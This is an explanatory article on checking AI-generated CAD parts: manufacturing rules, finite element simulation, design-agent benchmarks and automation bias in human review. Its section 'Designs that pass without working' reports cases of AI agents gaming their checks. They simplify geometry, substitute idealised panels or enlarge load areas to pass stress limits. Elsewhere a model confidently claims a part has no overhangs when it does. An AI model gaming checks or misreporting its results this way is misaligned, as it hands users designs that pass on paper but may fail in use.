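A manufacturing-rule check compares a part with the limits of a process and a machine. These limits are the same for every part, so the check can find a wall too thin to print or a corner no cutter can reach, even if the request was vague. Checking a hole's position, by contrast, requires someone to supply a target value for that particular part.

Suppose a bracket holds a small rectangular sensor. The bracket is a block 80 × 40 mm and 30 mm high, with a vertical hole for an M5 bolt at each end. The sensor sits in a 44 × 24 mm pocket, 24 mm deep, in the top of the block, with 0.5 mm of clearance on each side. The CAD program cuts the pocket by subtracting a box, so its four vertical corners are perfectly sharp. A desktop 3D printer can make this bracket, but a milling machine can't make it as drawn.

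### From faces to features

The bracket's B-rep lists 13 faces but doesn't record that five of them form a pocket. Before software can apply a rule about pockets, it has to find them, a step called *feature recognition*. Hand-written rules can do this for simple shapes, for instance by checking for a flat floor surrounded by walls. These rules work less well when features overlap, so many newer systems use a neural network trained on graphs that show which faces touch.

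*MillBill* (2026), a system that plans how to mill a given part, uses a network to assign each face a type, such as hole, pocket, slot or chamfer, and to group the faces that belong to one feature. Ordinary code then measures each feature on the B-rep. For a hole, it finds the diameter, the depth and whether both ends are open. For a pocket, it finds the depth, the narrowest width and the smallest corner radius. The network can still mislabel a face, but these measurements come from exact geometry.

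The remaining steps are simple. The software looks up the limits for the chosen process, material and machine, compares them with the measurements, and lists the violations. A useful report on the bracket would identify the pocket and give its corner radius of 0 mm and the radius of the smallest cutter in the workshop.

### Printed, milled or moulded

In filament printing, each layer must rest on something. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit for an unsupported overhang at roughly 45° from vertical. With layers 0.2 mm high, a 45° surface steps outwards by 0.2 mm per layer, so half of a 0.4 mm line of plastic still rests on the line below. At 60° the step is 0.35 mm, and nearly the whole line is unsupported. Line width also limits wall thickness, since two lines side by side take up 0.8 mm.

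With its pocket facing up, the bracket passes both rules because it has no overhangs and its thinnest section is the 6 mm floor. If the bracket is printed upside down, the floor becomes a ceiling that spans 24 mm without support, so a printing check has to consider the part's orientation as well as its shape.

A milling cutter is round, so it leaves a rounded corner where two pocket walls meet. A thinner cutter leaves a smaller radius but bends more easily. Dassault Systèmes' *CNC Milling Finishing and Design Guidelines* limits the depth of a cut to 10 times the cutter's diameter in aluminium and 5 times in steel. For a 24 mm deep pocket, the cutter must be at least 2.4 mm wide in aluminium and 4.8 mm in steel, so the smallest corner radii are 1.2 and 2.4 mm. Autodesk and the manufacturing service Hubs recommend a radius of at least a third of the depth, which is 8 mm for this pocket. Autodesk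 also warns against a cutter that only just fits the corner, because it suddenly cuts much more metal there and can chatter or break.

The sensor has square corners, so it fits into a pocket with rounded corners only if the clearance on each side is at least 0.29 times the corner radius. With 0.5 mm of clearance, the largest usable radius is 1.7 mm.

| Pocket corners | Can a mill cut them? | Does the sensor fit? |
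|---|---|---|
| Sharp | No | Yes |
| 1.7 mm radius | With a 3 mm cutter in aluminium, but too deep for steel | Just |
| 8 mm radius | Easily | No |
| Sharp, with T-bone undercuts | Yes, with an 8 mm cutter | Yes |

Hubs suggests a T-bone undercut where a corner must stay square. The cutter runs slightly past the corner into one wall, so the rounded part lies outside the pocket.

A program that applied the one-third rule would choose 8 mm, making the bracket easy to mill but useless for holding the sensor. To choose well, the program needs the sensor's dimensions, which aren't in the bracket's geometry. The workshop may also make the change itself. According to JLCCNC's *CNC Machining Design Guideline*, the company cuts sharp internal corners to radii from its own table unless the customer gives other instructions.

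Injection moulding would require a different bracket. A moulded part shrinks onto the mould as it cools, so its walls need a slight taper, called *draft*, to let it slide off. With 1° of draft, a common minimum, each pocket wall slopes inwards by 0.42 mm between the opening and the floor. If the opening stays the same size, the sensor has only 0.08 mm of clearance at the bottom. The bracket's ends are also 18 mm thick, far thicker than a normal moulded wall. Baltadouros and Duflou (2026), in *Process-Aware Thickness Analysis in CAD Models using Hybrid Geometric Methods*, explain that thick regions take longer to cool and cause sink marks (dents in the surface), while abrupt changes in thickness promote warping.

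### What a short list of rules misses

The benchmark *CADEngBench* applies three manufacturing limits: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. The sharp-cornered bracket passes all three. *CADEngBench* acknowledges that these limits don't cover tool access, undercuts, draft or tolerances.

Even with these modest limits, only 432 of 1,030 valid solids met all the stated requirements. The failures include parts with wrong dimensions or missing holes, so the count doesn't show how many failed on manufacturability alone. The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

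A pocket can satisfy the usual rules and still be impossible to machine because no standard cutter is both thin enough and long enough, as Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026) point out in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*. For the bracket with 1.7 mm corners, a 3 mm cutter must stick out of its holder by at least 24 mm, or the much wider holder will hit the rim. *MillBill* tests for this with a library of cutters and their lengths, and considers cutting from all six sides of the block. In simulations of 100 test parts, 97.4% of the surface came out within 0.1 mm of the design, compared with 66.4% when the machine could cut only from above.

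*MillBill* labels a corner as inherent if it is too sharp for any available cutter, and doesn't treat it as an error to fix. If a 6 mm cutter milled the bracket's pocket, the metal left in the corners would affect only about 2.5% of the surface, so the bracket would score 97.5% even though the sensor wouldn't fit.

Even wall thickness is harder to measure than it sounds. Baltadouros and Duflou compare two methods, one using rays and the other spheres. The first sends a ray from the surface straight into the part and measures the distance to the other side. If there is no wall directly opposite, the ray travels on and gives a value that is far too large. The second finds the largest sphere that fits inside the part and touches the surface at that point. Only a small sphere fits near an edge, so on top of the bracket, 1 mm from an outer edge, its diameter is 2 mm, although the surrounding metal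 is many times thicker. A minimum-wall check that used spheres would raise false alarms along the edges of almost any part. Baltadouros and Duflou therefore use rays for milling, where the main concern is thin walls, and spheres for moulding, where the main concern is thick walls.

A minimum-thickness check also misses slender ribs. A rib 2 mm thick and 45 mm tall passes a 1.5 mm limit but can bend away from the cutter. Their software also checks the ratio of height to thickness, which is 22.5 for this rib, above the critical value of 20 in their example. The number of warnings depends on the thresholds the user sets. In the same example, no part of the surface was thinner than the critical 1.5 mm, but 17.4% of the surface triangles triggered a warning because the warning level was 5 mm. If most warnings flag harmless features, users will probably stop reading them.

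### AgentsCAD and the birdhouse

Many rule checks report a problem and leave the repair to a person. George and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed AgentsCAD, which also tries to repair parts for filament printing. Ordinary code reads a STEP file, measures every face and flags overhangs. A neural network labels the faces by feature type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives these results as structured text and proposes changes, which code applies. GPT-4o then answers yes-or-no questions about pictures of the modified part, as in CADCodeVerify.

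Code finds the overhangs, so the language model can't miss one or dismiss it. The paper is unclear about the threshold, giving 45° in its summary and 0° in its description of the method.

The language model goes through repairs in a fixed order. It starts with turning the whole part, because a better orientation can remove an overhang without changing the shape. Local changes come next, such as a chamfer or a teardrop, which gives a horizontal hole a pointed roof that can print without support. Adding support structures is third, and splitting the part is the last resort.

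The labelling network learned from a dataset of 59,665 parts and labelled 85.0% of the test faces correctly. Its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common feature types equal weight, was 0.785. At 85% accuracy per face, a part with nine faces would have all its labels right only 23% of the time if errors were independent. The actual figure is probably higher, because the errors cluster at the borders between features.

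George and colleagues mention two test parts but report results for only one, a birdhouse with nine faces. Two were horizontal round holes, and the code flagged both. The language model compared several orientations, but another component overrode its choice and turned the birdhouse so that one hole pointed upwards. That component also rejected two unnecessary chamfers and chose a teardrop for the other hole. A repeated check found no overhangs that needed attention, and the part's volume had fallen by 0.75%. GPT-4o could not determine from the pictures whether the wall thickness was still acceptable. A diagram of the system ends with a 3D print, but the results include no measurements of one.

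One birdhouse is weak evidence of how often AgentsCAD succeeds. The more useful result came from adding two tools that calculate the effect of a rotation. In early runs without them, the language model proposed turning a face by +45° when the correct rotation was −30°, then confidently described the part as free of overhangs. With the tools, such errors disappeared from all the test cases.

The overhang check would pass a teardrop-shaped hole in a birdhouse, where the shape is harmless, and also in a 40 mm bearing seat. In the bearing seat, the teardrop would remove the top quarter of the circle that holds the bearing and leave a point about 8 mm above the circle.

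### Where the limits come from

*Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes a free library of 33 skills. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a request needs it. One skill adapts AgentsCAD for general use, and another reviews parts for machining, sheet metal, moulding and 3D printing. The library's instructions require every important number to come from a calculation with stated inputs and units, never from the model's own arithmetic. If a check fails or cannot run, the agent should report the result as unverified.

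These are sensible instructions, but the paper doesn't test whether they improve manufacturability reviews. Its five case studies cover lattices, rockets, pores in metal prints, settings for printing with plastic powder, and finding equations that fit data. In a rerun, their scripts passed all 68 automated tests that could run without optional software, but none of those tests covers the AgentsCAD skill or the manufacturing review. Running scripts directly also doesn't show whether an agent would pick the right skill and follow it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues leave comparing agents with and without skills to future work.

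Without a skill or a rule table, a language model may give a limit from its training data that belongs to another material or process. Xometry's *Design Tips For CNC Machining* gives a standard minimum wall thickness of 0.794 mm for metals and 1.5 mm for plastics, because thin walls vibrate during cutting. A model that applied a limit of about 0.8 mm to a milled plastic cover would approve a 1 mm wall, which is below the minimum for plastics.

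A model can also recall a number without the context that explains how strict it is. The 1.2 mm corner for the aluminium bracket is close to the limit of what a cutter can do, while the 8 mm corner is a recommendation for easier and cleaner work. The three decimals in Xometry's 0.794 mm wall thickness come from converting 1/32 of an inch to millimetres, and a 0.78 mm wall isn't impossible.

According to earthtojake, the text-to-cad plug-in's manufacturing review gives the measurement and cites the rule behind every finding, so a user can check whether the rule applies. The plug-in also has a separate check for files going to SendCutSend, a fabrication service. Limits from the company that will make the part are usually the best ones to use, because they reflect its machines.

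### Asking a model for its opinion

Some systems use a language model to judge manufacturability instead of applying fixed limits. In the benchmark *MUSE* (2026), a vision-language model writes a separate list of criteria for each design, covering function, manufacturability and assembly. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) uses a similar model to review assembly steps from pictures and a structured record. Its prompt includes instructions not to give generic advice or pad the answer with weak content, presumably because models tend to do both.

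A *deterministic* rule check always gives the same verdict for the same part and limits. Its mistakes are repeatable, so a developer can find the faulty rule and correct it. A language model's opinion may change from one run to the next, and a picture may not show whether a corner has a radius of 0 or 0.5 mm. But an opinion can cover problems for which nobody has written a rule, such as a screw that a hand cannot reach.

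A trained classifier is a third option. Deylami and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge whether a block with a hole, a pocket or both can be machined, using its dimensions and tolerances. For blocks with both features, it passed 14% of the designs that couldn't be made and rejected 7% of those that could. If half the designs it checked couldn't be made, neither could about 13% of those it passed. Half the designs in the dataset were deliberately close to a limit, so ordinary parts might be easier to judge.

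But the correct answers in this dataset came from a script that applied written rules and checked which tools were available. Running that script on a new design would always give the right answer by those rules. A classifier makes more sense where nobody can write the rules down.

*MillBill* gives some evidence on how much a language model adds once geometric software does the calculations. The system got 97.4% of the surface within tolerance with its language model and 97.0% without it. GPT-6 Astra, writing its own geometry and toolpath code, reached 94.3% on the 99 parts with a valid score. The small model that *MillBill* uses reached 7.9% when it worked alone, less than the 10.6% that the uncut blocks would have scored. The comparison with Astra somewhat favours *MillBill*, which could revise its plans after simulated cuts, while Astra got no such feedback. At a stricter tolerance of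 0.05 mm, Astra scored slightly higher, with 90.2% against 89.3%.

### Circuit boards

Rule checks are easier to apply to circuit boards. A board file already identifies each item as a track, pad or hole, and records which electrical connection it belongs to, so the software doesn't need feature recognition. A design rule check mostly measures widths and distances. If two copper tracks are too close together, the chemical that removes unwanted copper may leave a bridge between them.

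The industry standard IPC-2221 gives general design rules, including wider gaps for higher voltages. Fabricators publish their own minimum track widths, gaps and hole sizes, and designers load these into the layout software. The software checks a board only against the limits they load, so a board with gaps of 0.12 mm passes a check set to 0.1 mm, but a fabricator that needs 0.15 mm may reject it.

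As mentioned earlier, a board can pass its rule checks with a resistor of the wrong value. Suppose a voltage regulator uses two resistors to set its output:

output = 0.8 V × (1 + R₁ / R₂)

With R₁ = 31.6 kΩ and R₂ = 10 kΩ, the output is 3.3 V. If a language model swaps the two values, the output is 1.05 V, and chips that need 3.3 V won't start. The resistors can have the same physical size, so no distance on the board changes and the board still passes a manufacturing-rule check. It also passes an electrical rule check because every pin is still connected.

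Diode, which built Anthropic's prototype boards, therefore adds other checks. Software traces the power connections and checks for unconnected pins and wrongly wired supplies. Diode also simulates circuits automatically because, as Ur Rehman writes, models "can sound confident about circuits that would never work". A simulation would show the 1.05 V immediately. It would not reveal that a connector's pads are a mirror image of the real component's pins, because the simulation includes only the connections, not the connector's physical shape.

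## What does simulation add, and what can it not settle?

Manufacturing rules apply to a part whatever its purpose, but whether the part is strong enough depends on what it has to carry. A bracket that easily holds a sensor may break under an engine. Once someone specifies the load, software can estimate how the part will respond, usually by finite element analysis.

### Two strips of aluminium

Suppose someone clamps one end of an aluminium strip in a vice and pushes down 50 mm from the jaws with a force of 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg. The strip is 20 mm wide. For such a simple shape, two textbook formulas are enough:

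highest stress = 6 F L / (b t²)

deflection = 4 F L³ / (E b t³)

F is the force, L its distance from the vice, b the width and t the thickness. E is the stiffness of the material, about 69,000 MPa for aluminium. (A megapascal, MPa, is one newton per square millimetre.)

| Thickness | Highest stress | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 94 MPa | 0.57 mm |
| 2 mm | 375 MPa | 4.5 mm |

Halving the thickness multiplies the stress by four and the deflection by eight. The common alloy 6061-T6 has a yield strength of about 276 MPa, and above that stress the metal stays bent once unloaded. The thin strip would therefore stay bent under a load from which the thick one recovers. The 4.5 mm deflection comes from formulas that apply only while the metal springs back, so the real 2 mm strip would sag further. It probably wouldn't fold, because a solid strip can carry about 1.5 times the load at which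 its surface begins to yield, or 110 N here.

The two strips look alike on screen. Both are valid solids that a workshop could make, and a dimension check can distinguish them only if the request specified a thickness.

### From a shape to a verdict

No such formula exists for a bracket with ribs, holes and rounded corners. Finite element analysis gets round this in six steps:

1. The software divides the part into a mesh of small elements, often tetrahedra, which meet at points called nodes.
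2. The user enters the material's properties, such as its stiffness.
3. The user marks the supports, where the part can't move. On the strip, this is the end in the vice.
4. The user specifies where the loads act, how large they are and in which direction they push.
5. The solver finds how far each node moves before all the forces balance, and calculates the stress in each element from its change of shape.
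6. The user compares the results with limits. For metals this usually means the *von Mises stress*, a single number that combines the stresses in all directions and can be compared with the yield strength.

The fifth step solves the equation K u = f, where f holds the forces, u the unknown movements and K the stiffness of the part. If the only unknown is how far the 4 mm strip moves under the load, K is a single number, 177 N/mm, and u = 100 / 177 = 0.57 mm. A mesh with 170,000 nodes has about half a million unknowns, but the equation has the same form.

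The CAD model supplies only the shape. The material, supports, loads and limits have to come from somewhere else. If a language model guesses them, the solver will compute precise results from those guesses, even if they are wrong.

### Fifty briefs and 400 first attempts

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* introduced Hephaestus-CCX, a benchmark that grades designs by simulation, in May 2026. Its 20 briefs for single parts and 30 for assemblies are adapted from patents, datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions. Each brief has requirements that a program can check. For the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle, they include a tube diameter of 25.4 mm, a maximum stress of 246.7 MPa, no more than 25 mm of movement near the driver's helmet, and a safety margin of 1.5 against buckling in a rollover. A sample brief for a satellite equipment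 box in 6061-T6 limits the stress to about 221 MPa, which is the yield strength divided by 1.25.

The agent writes a CadQuery program, exports a STEP file and names the surfaces where the supports and loads belong. The benchmark's software then meshes the part and runs CalculiX, a free finite element solver.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement, and the best configuration met about a fifth of the requirements on average. After one round of feedback from the simulation, one of the 400 revised designs passed, and the average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 percentage points.

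In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts at each brief and spent an average of 68 minutes on it. Nine of the 50 designs passed, and on average a design met 60.5% of its requirements. That average was 38.8% after two attempts in a shorter run, and about 16% after one.

Besides allowing extra attempts, the long run had the agent plan each design in a structured form and gave it pictures from the second attempt onward. After the sixth attempt, the feedback also showed how far the design was from meeting each failed requirement and which load caused the failure. The scores jumped after the pictures were added and again after the feedback became more detailed. It makes sense that "30% too much stress at the root" would help a designer more than "stress check failed", but the researchers ran the experiment only once, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

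The score of zero out of 400 also makes the structures look worse than they were. Three of the nine designs that eventually passed were already mostly sound when they failed, but the grader couldn't find a mass or another value under the name it expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released much stronger models since May than the ones tested, and these would probably score considerably higher.

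The picture tool shows the agent each design from 21 viewpoints: 12 ordinary views, six close-ups and three see-through views of the interior. With this tool alone, GPT-5.5 went from meeting 19.4% of the requirements to 29.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 17%. More pictures didn't always help in a separate test on assemblies from Autodesk's Fusion 360 Gallery, where the researchers measured the overlap between boxes drawn around the generated and reference designs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.397 without pictures, 0.515 with seven views and 0.505 with 21.

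Some faults don't show in any picture. A spacecraft panel from the long run looked right and was easily strong enough, but it was more than ten times too heavy for its area.

### Learning from a simulator

*PhyCAD* uses simulation to train a model, which then designs parts without running any simulations. During training, the model writes four programs for each prompt. Each program's level, from 0 to 3, is the number of stages it passes: valid solid, then size and features, then simulation. The training signal for each program is

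A = (level − average level of the four) + 0.25 × rank

The rank runs from −1 to 1 and compares a program only with others at its level, for instance by how far each exceeds the stress limit. It can shift the comparison between two programs by at most 0.5, while a difference in level counts for at least 1. A design that clears one more stage therefore always gets a stronger signal, so a model can't make up for a part of the wrong size by making it lighter.

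This ordering mattered a lot. One small Qwen model met all the requirements in 21.8% of 3,373 test tasks after learning from example programs. Further training with an ordinary combined score reduced this to 18.8%, while training with levels raised it to 39.5%. The best model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 58.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 15.5%, but they had to answer in one go and had no training on this kind of task.

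The published pass rates suggest that Claude's main problem was excess weight. Adding metal is the easiest way to pass a stress check, but it can push a design over the mass limit. The simulation worked for 70.7% of Claude's designs, 46.5% met the deflection limit and 49.9% met the stress limit, so at least 25.7% met both. Only 8.4% also met the mass limit, so at least two-thirds of the designs that were strong and stiff enough were too heavy.

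The tasks are rather artificial. A rule finds the two surfaces that are farthest apart, fixes the part at one end and pulls on the other with 100 kN, about the weight of ten tonnes. The material is always the same steel. The limits come from simulating an existing part and adding 10% to the results, so they have little to do with when the part would break. In one example the stress limit is 4.7 MPa, roughly a fiftieth of what ordinary structural steel can withstand.

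An older paper, *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), found that general-purpose models made poor use of simulation results. In its benchmark, RocketBench, a model chooses a rocket's motor, dimensions, materials and parachutes, receives the results of a simulated flight and tries again. In one task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 m at low cost and land gently. Claude 3.7 improved from 63.0 points to 74.8 in nine rounds, but levelled off at 75.7 when given 30. A person with several years of experience in university rocketry began at 44.3 and reached 76.6 by the fifth round. In a harder task, the rocket had to land near a point 5.65 km away. The person scored 91.6, while the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 71.8.

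The gap in the first task is tiny, and a single person is a weak baseline. The feedback did help the models, since the best of ten independent designs by Claude scored only 69.7. But a 7-billion-parameter model that Simonds trained on the simulator beat the person in both tasks, scoring 80.0 and 95.6. Better designs were evidently possible in the simulator than the general models could find. GPT-5.5's progress on Hephaestus-CCX suggests that newer models use such feedback better.

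### A load that nobody stated

An experiment in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on assumptions. Wilke gave a group of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 only one photograph of a steel shelf bracket. In 22 minutes and for about $1, the agents built a mesh, ran seven simulations and reported that the bracket would fail.

Nobody had told the agents the load, so they assumed 200 N spread along the arm, which seemed typical for a household shelf. This gave a bending stress of 480 MPa at the corner, far above the 200 MPa yield strength they had also assumed. If the same 200 N hangs from the tip, the stress doubles to 960 MPa. They calculated that the bracket would be acceptable up to 46 N. Their conclusion that the bracket fails therefore depends on the load they assumed.

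They also had to guess how the wall holds the bracket, and sensibly tried three possibilities:

| Assumed support | Peak stress | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Whole back face fixed | 799 MPa | 6.6 mm |
| All three screw holes fixed | 1,651 MPa | 10.8 mm |
| Top hole fixed, the other two free to slide vertically | 2,024 MPa | 11.2 mm |

The verdict was the same each time, but it might have differed under a smaller load. An agent that tried only the first support would have reported less than half the peak stress found with the second.

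The agents also underestimated the bracket's size. They estimated an arm 125 mm long and 2.5 mm thick, but Wilke later measured 150 mm and 3.0 mm. The errors happened to cancel in the simple formula for deflection, which depends on L³/t³, because both estimates were too small by the same factor. Bending stress depends on L/t², so the correct dimensions would have given 400 MPa instead of 480 MPa.

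### Meshes, materials and home-made solvers

The peak stresses in the table aren't physically meaningful. They occur at the edge of the fixed area, where the mathematical stress has no upper limit, so a finer mesh gives a higher number. When the agents used a coarser mesh for the second case, the peak fell from 1,651 to 1,166 MPa, while the deflection changed by only 2.7%. The agents identified this problem and based their verdict on the bending stress at the corner.

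A grader that uses the highest stress in the part could reject a good design because of such a point. *PhyCAD* avoids this by ignoring the most stressed 1% of the volume, but a small notch where a real crack would start could also fall within that 1%. The usual check is to refine the mesh and see whether the stress at the place of interest approaches a steady value.

A coarse mesh can also make a part seem too stiff. Each of the simplest tetrahedral elements can represent only one uniform stress, but the bent strip stretches on top and compresses underneath. With only one layer of these elements through its thickness, the simulated 2 mm strip would bend much less than the real one.

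Wrong material data can change the conclusion about whether a part is strong enough without changing the calculated stresses. The alloy 6061 also comes in a soft, annealed condition with the same stiffness but a yield strength of around 55 MPa. A 4 mm strip of it has the same calculated stress of 94 MPa and the same deflection of 0.57 mm, but it would stay bent. The strength of plastics also depends on temperature, so a simulation with room-temperature data would not have shown that the printed elbow in the light aircraft would soften.

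These systems at least rely on established solvers. If a language model writes its own finite element code, the calculation itself may be wrong. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had 15 models write such code for 17 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of attempts without running any code. They also studied 249 failed programs from agents that could test their work before submitting it. In 73.1% of these, the agent's tests didn't cover enough, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code.

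Hamdi and colleagues then had a second agent do the testing, which could run the program but not read its source. These pairs had an 88.8% chance of solving a task in all three attempts, compared with 78.8% for the best agent working alone. Some of this improvement may come from the models, because the pairs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which none of the agents working alone had used.

Agents that run simulations are also inconsistent. *MarkovSim* (2026) reports that its agent may solve a problem in one run and fail on it in the next. Its developers tested the agent on six reference problems, some from NAFEMS, an organisation that publishes simulation problems with known answers. Anyone can run a smaller test of this kind by asking an agent to simulate the plain 4 mm strip before a real part. If the answers are far from 94 MPa and 0.57 mm, something in the set-up is wrong.

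### Designs that pass without working

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In some, the system met its stated objective in a way that defeated the objective's purpose. A simple example is a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a reward for reducing visible clutter and hides things under the table.

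Something similar can happen to the aluminium strip if an agent has to make it as light as possible while keeping the stress under 221 MPa. The best answer is a thickness of 2.61 mm, where the stress just reaches the limit. If the user then hangs the load 65 mm from the vice instead of 50, the stress rises to 286 MPa and the strip stays bent. With the same change, the 4 mm strip would reach only 122 MPa. The agent met the brief, but it removed the spare strength that a cautious designer might have left.

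Some of the nine passing designs in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* raise the same concern. For a robotics competition launcher, the agent replaced the detailed geometry, which had caused high stresses and meshing errors, with a simpler solid body. For the overweight spacecraft panel, it kept the outline and switched to a lightweight equivalent of a sandwich panel. Engineers often simplify parts this way for analysis, but they also keep the detailed design. Someone would presumably still have to choose the panel's skins, core and adhesive before anyone could build it. The agent also stiffened a tool arm, but it gave the arm broader surfaces for the support and the load, which reduce the calculated stress even if the real bolts touch only a small area.

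Other passes were real improvements. A steel column that was too slender became a braced box with four main members, which met its strength and deflection limits without becoming too heavy.

A scoring formula can also make a serious failure look minor. In RocketBench's altitude task, staying in one piece counts for only 10% of the score, so a rocket that breaks up could in principle still get 90 points. A better grader would fail any rocket that breaks up. It would also test loads that the agent hasn't seen, as Wu did in CADAgentBench.

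### When to test the real part

A physical test is worth the trouble if a failure could hurt someone, or if the supports, loads or material in the simulation were guesses. It is also necessary when the likely cause of failure wasn't in the simulation. The analyses of the strip and the shelf bracket cover a steady load on a part in perfect condition, but not cracks that grow over thousands of load cycles, plastic that slowly sags, screws that work loose, or printed layers that separate. The rockets that Pak and colleagues launched flew straight, as their simulations predicted, but two failed during recovery.

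Testing the strip takes a few minutes. Someone clamps it in the vice, hangs a 10 kg weight 50 mm from the jaws, measures how far it sags and removes the weight. A sag of about 0.6 mm that disappears afterwards supports the assumptions about thickness, stiffness and clamping together. A sag of 1 mm shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the strip stays bent, the metal has yielded.

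One successful test of one sample is limited evidence. A plastic bracket can hold 10 kg for an hour and then droop over the following months. For a bookshelf, it is probably enough to load the bracket with twice the expected weight for a few weeks, somewhere the weight can fall harmlessly. A bicycle part needs repeated loading on several samples, because a part that survives one hard push can still crack after a year of riding.

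Simulation alone is often enough for choosing between two versions of a part, since a wrong load or stiffness affects both in much the same way. It may also be enough for a low-risk part with plenty of strength to spare. The stress in the 4 mm strip is about a third of the stress at which it would yield, so the strip would still spring back even if the real load were twice the estimate.

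## How much does human review reduce the risk, and who answers for the design?

Automated checks still depend on human judgement, because someone has to supply the load for a simulation or the target value for a measurement. A person can also review the finished design, but how much this helps depends on what they examine and whether a reassuring report from the tool has already convinced them.

### A bracket for a router

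Suppose someone asks a language model to design a wall bracket for an internet router. The bracket is strong enough, the router fits, and every dimension matches the request, but one side of the bracket covers the power socket. No automatic check fails, because the request didn't mention a cable. A reviewer who has installed a router would probably notice within a minute. They might also find two slots on the back of the router for hanging it on screws, and realise that the bracket is unnecessary.

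A current language model might well point out the cable too, if someone asked it to criticise the request. But a person can hold a printed bracket against the wall, feel it bend, or find a screw that no screwdriver can reach. The synthesizer maker's measurements of real components, described earlier, also added information from physical testing.

### What a picture hides

A render normally shows only the outside of a part. An aluminium block might have two drilled channels that should meet inside to carry cooling water. If one stops 2 mm short, the block still looks correct from every side, but no water flows through it. A *section view*, which cuts the model open on screen, shows the gap if the cut runs along the channels, but a cut elsewhere may show only solid metal.

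People also judge size poorly on a flat screen. In *Comparing Virtual Reality and Desktop Interface for Reviewing 3D CAD Models*, participants estimated dimensions more accurately in virtual reality than on a desktop. ENR's *CII Study Finds Virtual Reality Helps Reduce Design Errors* reports a similar result in construction, where people with less than three years' experience found twice as many design errors in virtual reality. A headset is probably unnecessary for a bracket, because the CAD program can give any dimension exactly.

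Looking at a design can still reveal an error that simple measurements miss. Sadik and Bujny (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, had GPT-4.5 write OpenSCAD programs for an L-bracket, and a person reviewed each attempt using scores that compared it with a correct bracket. One attempt matched the correct volume, surface area and overall dimensions exactly, but the published code puts its upright along the 40 mm side of the base instead of the 30 mm side.

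Alignment scores led the reviewer to the mistake, but a glance at the drawing beside the render should also have revealed it. A check on the centre of mass, which was off by about 6 mm, would have revealed it too. Sadik and Bujny conclude that numerical feedback leads to a correct part much faster than visual inspection, but they didn't test a group that used visual inspection alone.

### Engineers and a faulty catapult

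No published experiment seems to measure how many planted errors engineers find in CAD parts from a language model. The expert audit described earlier tested an automatic grader, and the engineer who carried it out was one of the researchers. The closest evidence is older and involves a simulation.

Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, recruited 54 technical staff, with a median of 12 years' work experience, from Draper Laboratory, a US engineering organisation. Each used a simulation of a toy catapult and tried to land a ball 2.44 m away by choosing between two values for each of seven factors, such as launch angle and arm material. The researchers had swapped the masses of the magnesium and aluminium arms without telling the engineers, and asked them to treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it.

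Half the engineers changed one factor at a time, and 14 of these 27 identified the mistake when the researchers questioned them afterwards. The other 27 followed a standard statistical plan in which any two trials differ in four of the seven factors. Only one of these engineers identified the mistake.

Aluminium is heavier than magnesium, so switching to the aluminium arm should have shortened the throw, but the throw got longer in the faulty simulation. Someone who had changed only the arm could notice the contradiction, while someone who had also changed three other things had no clear expectation to compare with the result. Knowing the physics also helped, but less than the choice of method.

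Almost half the engineers in the better group still missed the mistake, even though the researchers had made everyone predict each result in advance to keep them attentive. Someone reviewing a CAD program is in a similar position, with a plausible model from someone else and no warning that it contains an error. Changing one dimension at a time and predicting the effect should work for a CAD program as well as for the catapult simulation.

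### When the suggestion comes from an AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. A reviewer may follow bad advice, such as a tool's statement that an M5 bolt needs a 5.0 mm hole, or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

Most of the experiments with AI advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from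 79.7% to 19.8%.

People trained in AI still seem to be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and that group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the other. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large.

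In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the share of tumour cells. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. The 7% is much lower than the mammogram figures, but it isn't comparable with them because the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right. Making an initial judgement may also have protected the experts, since deciding before seeing the AI's answer is known to reduce over-reliance. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

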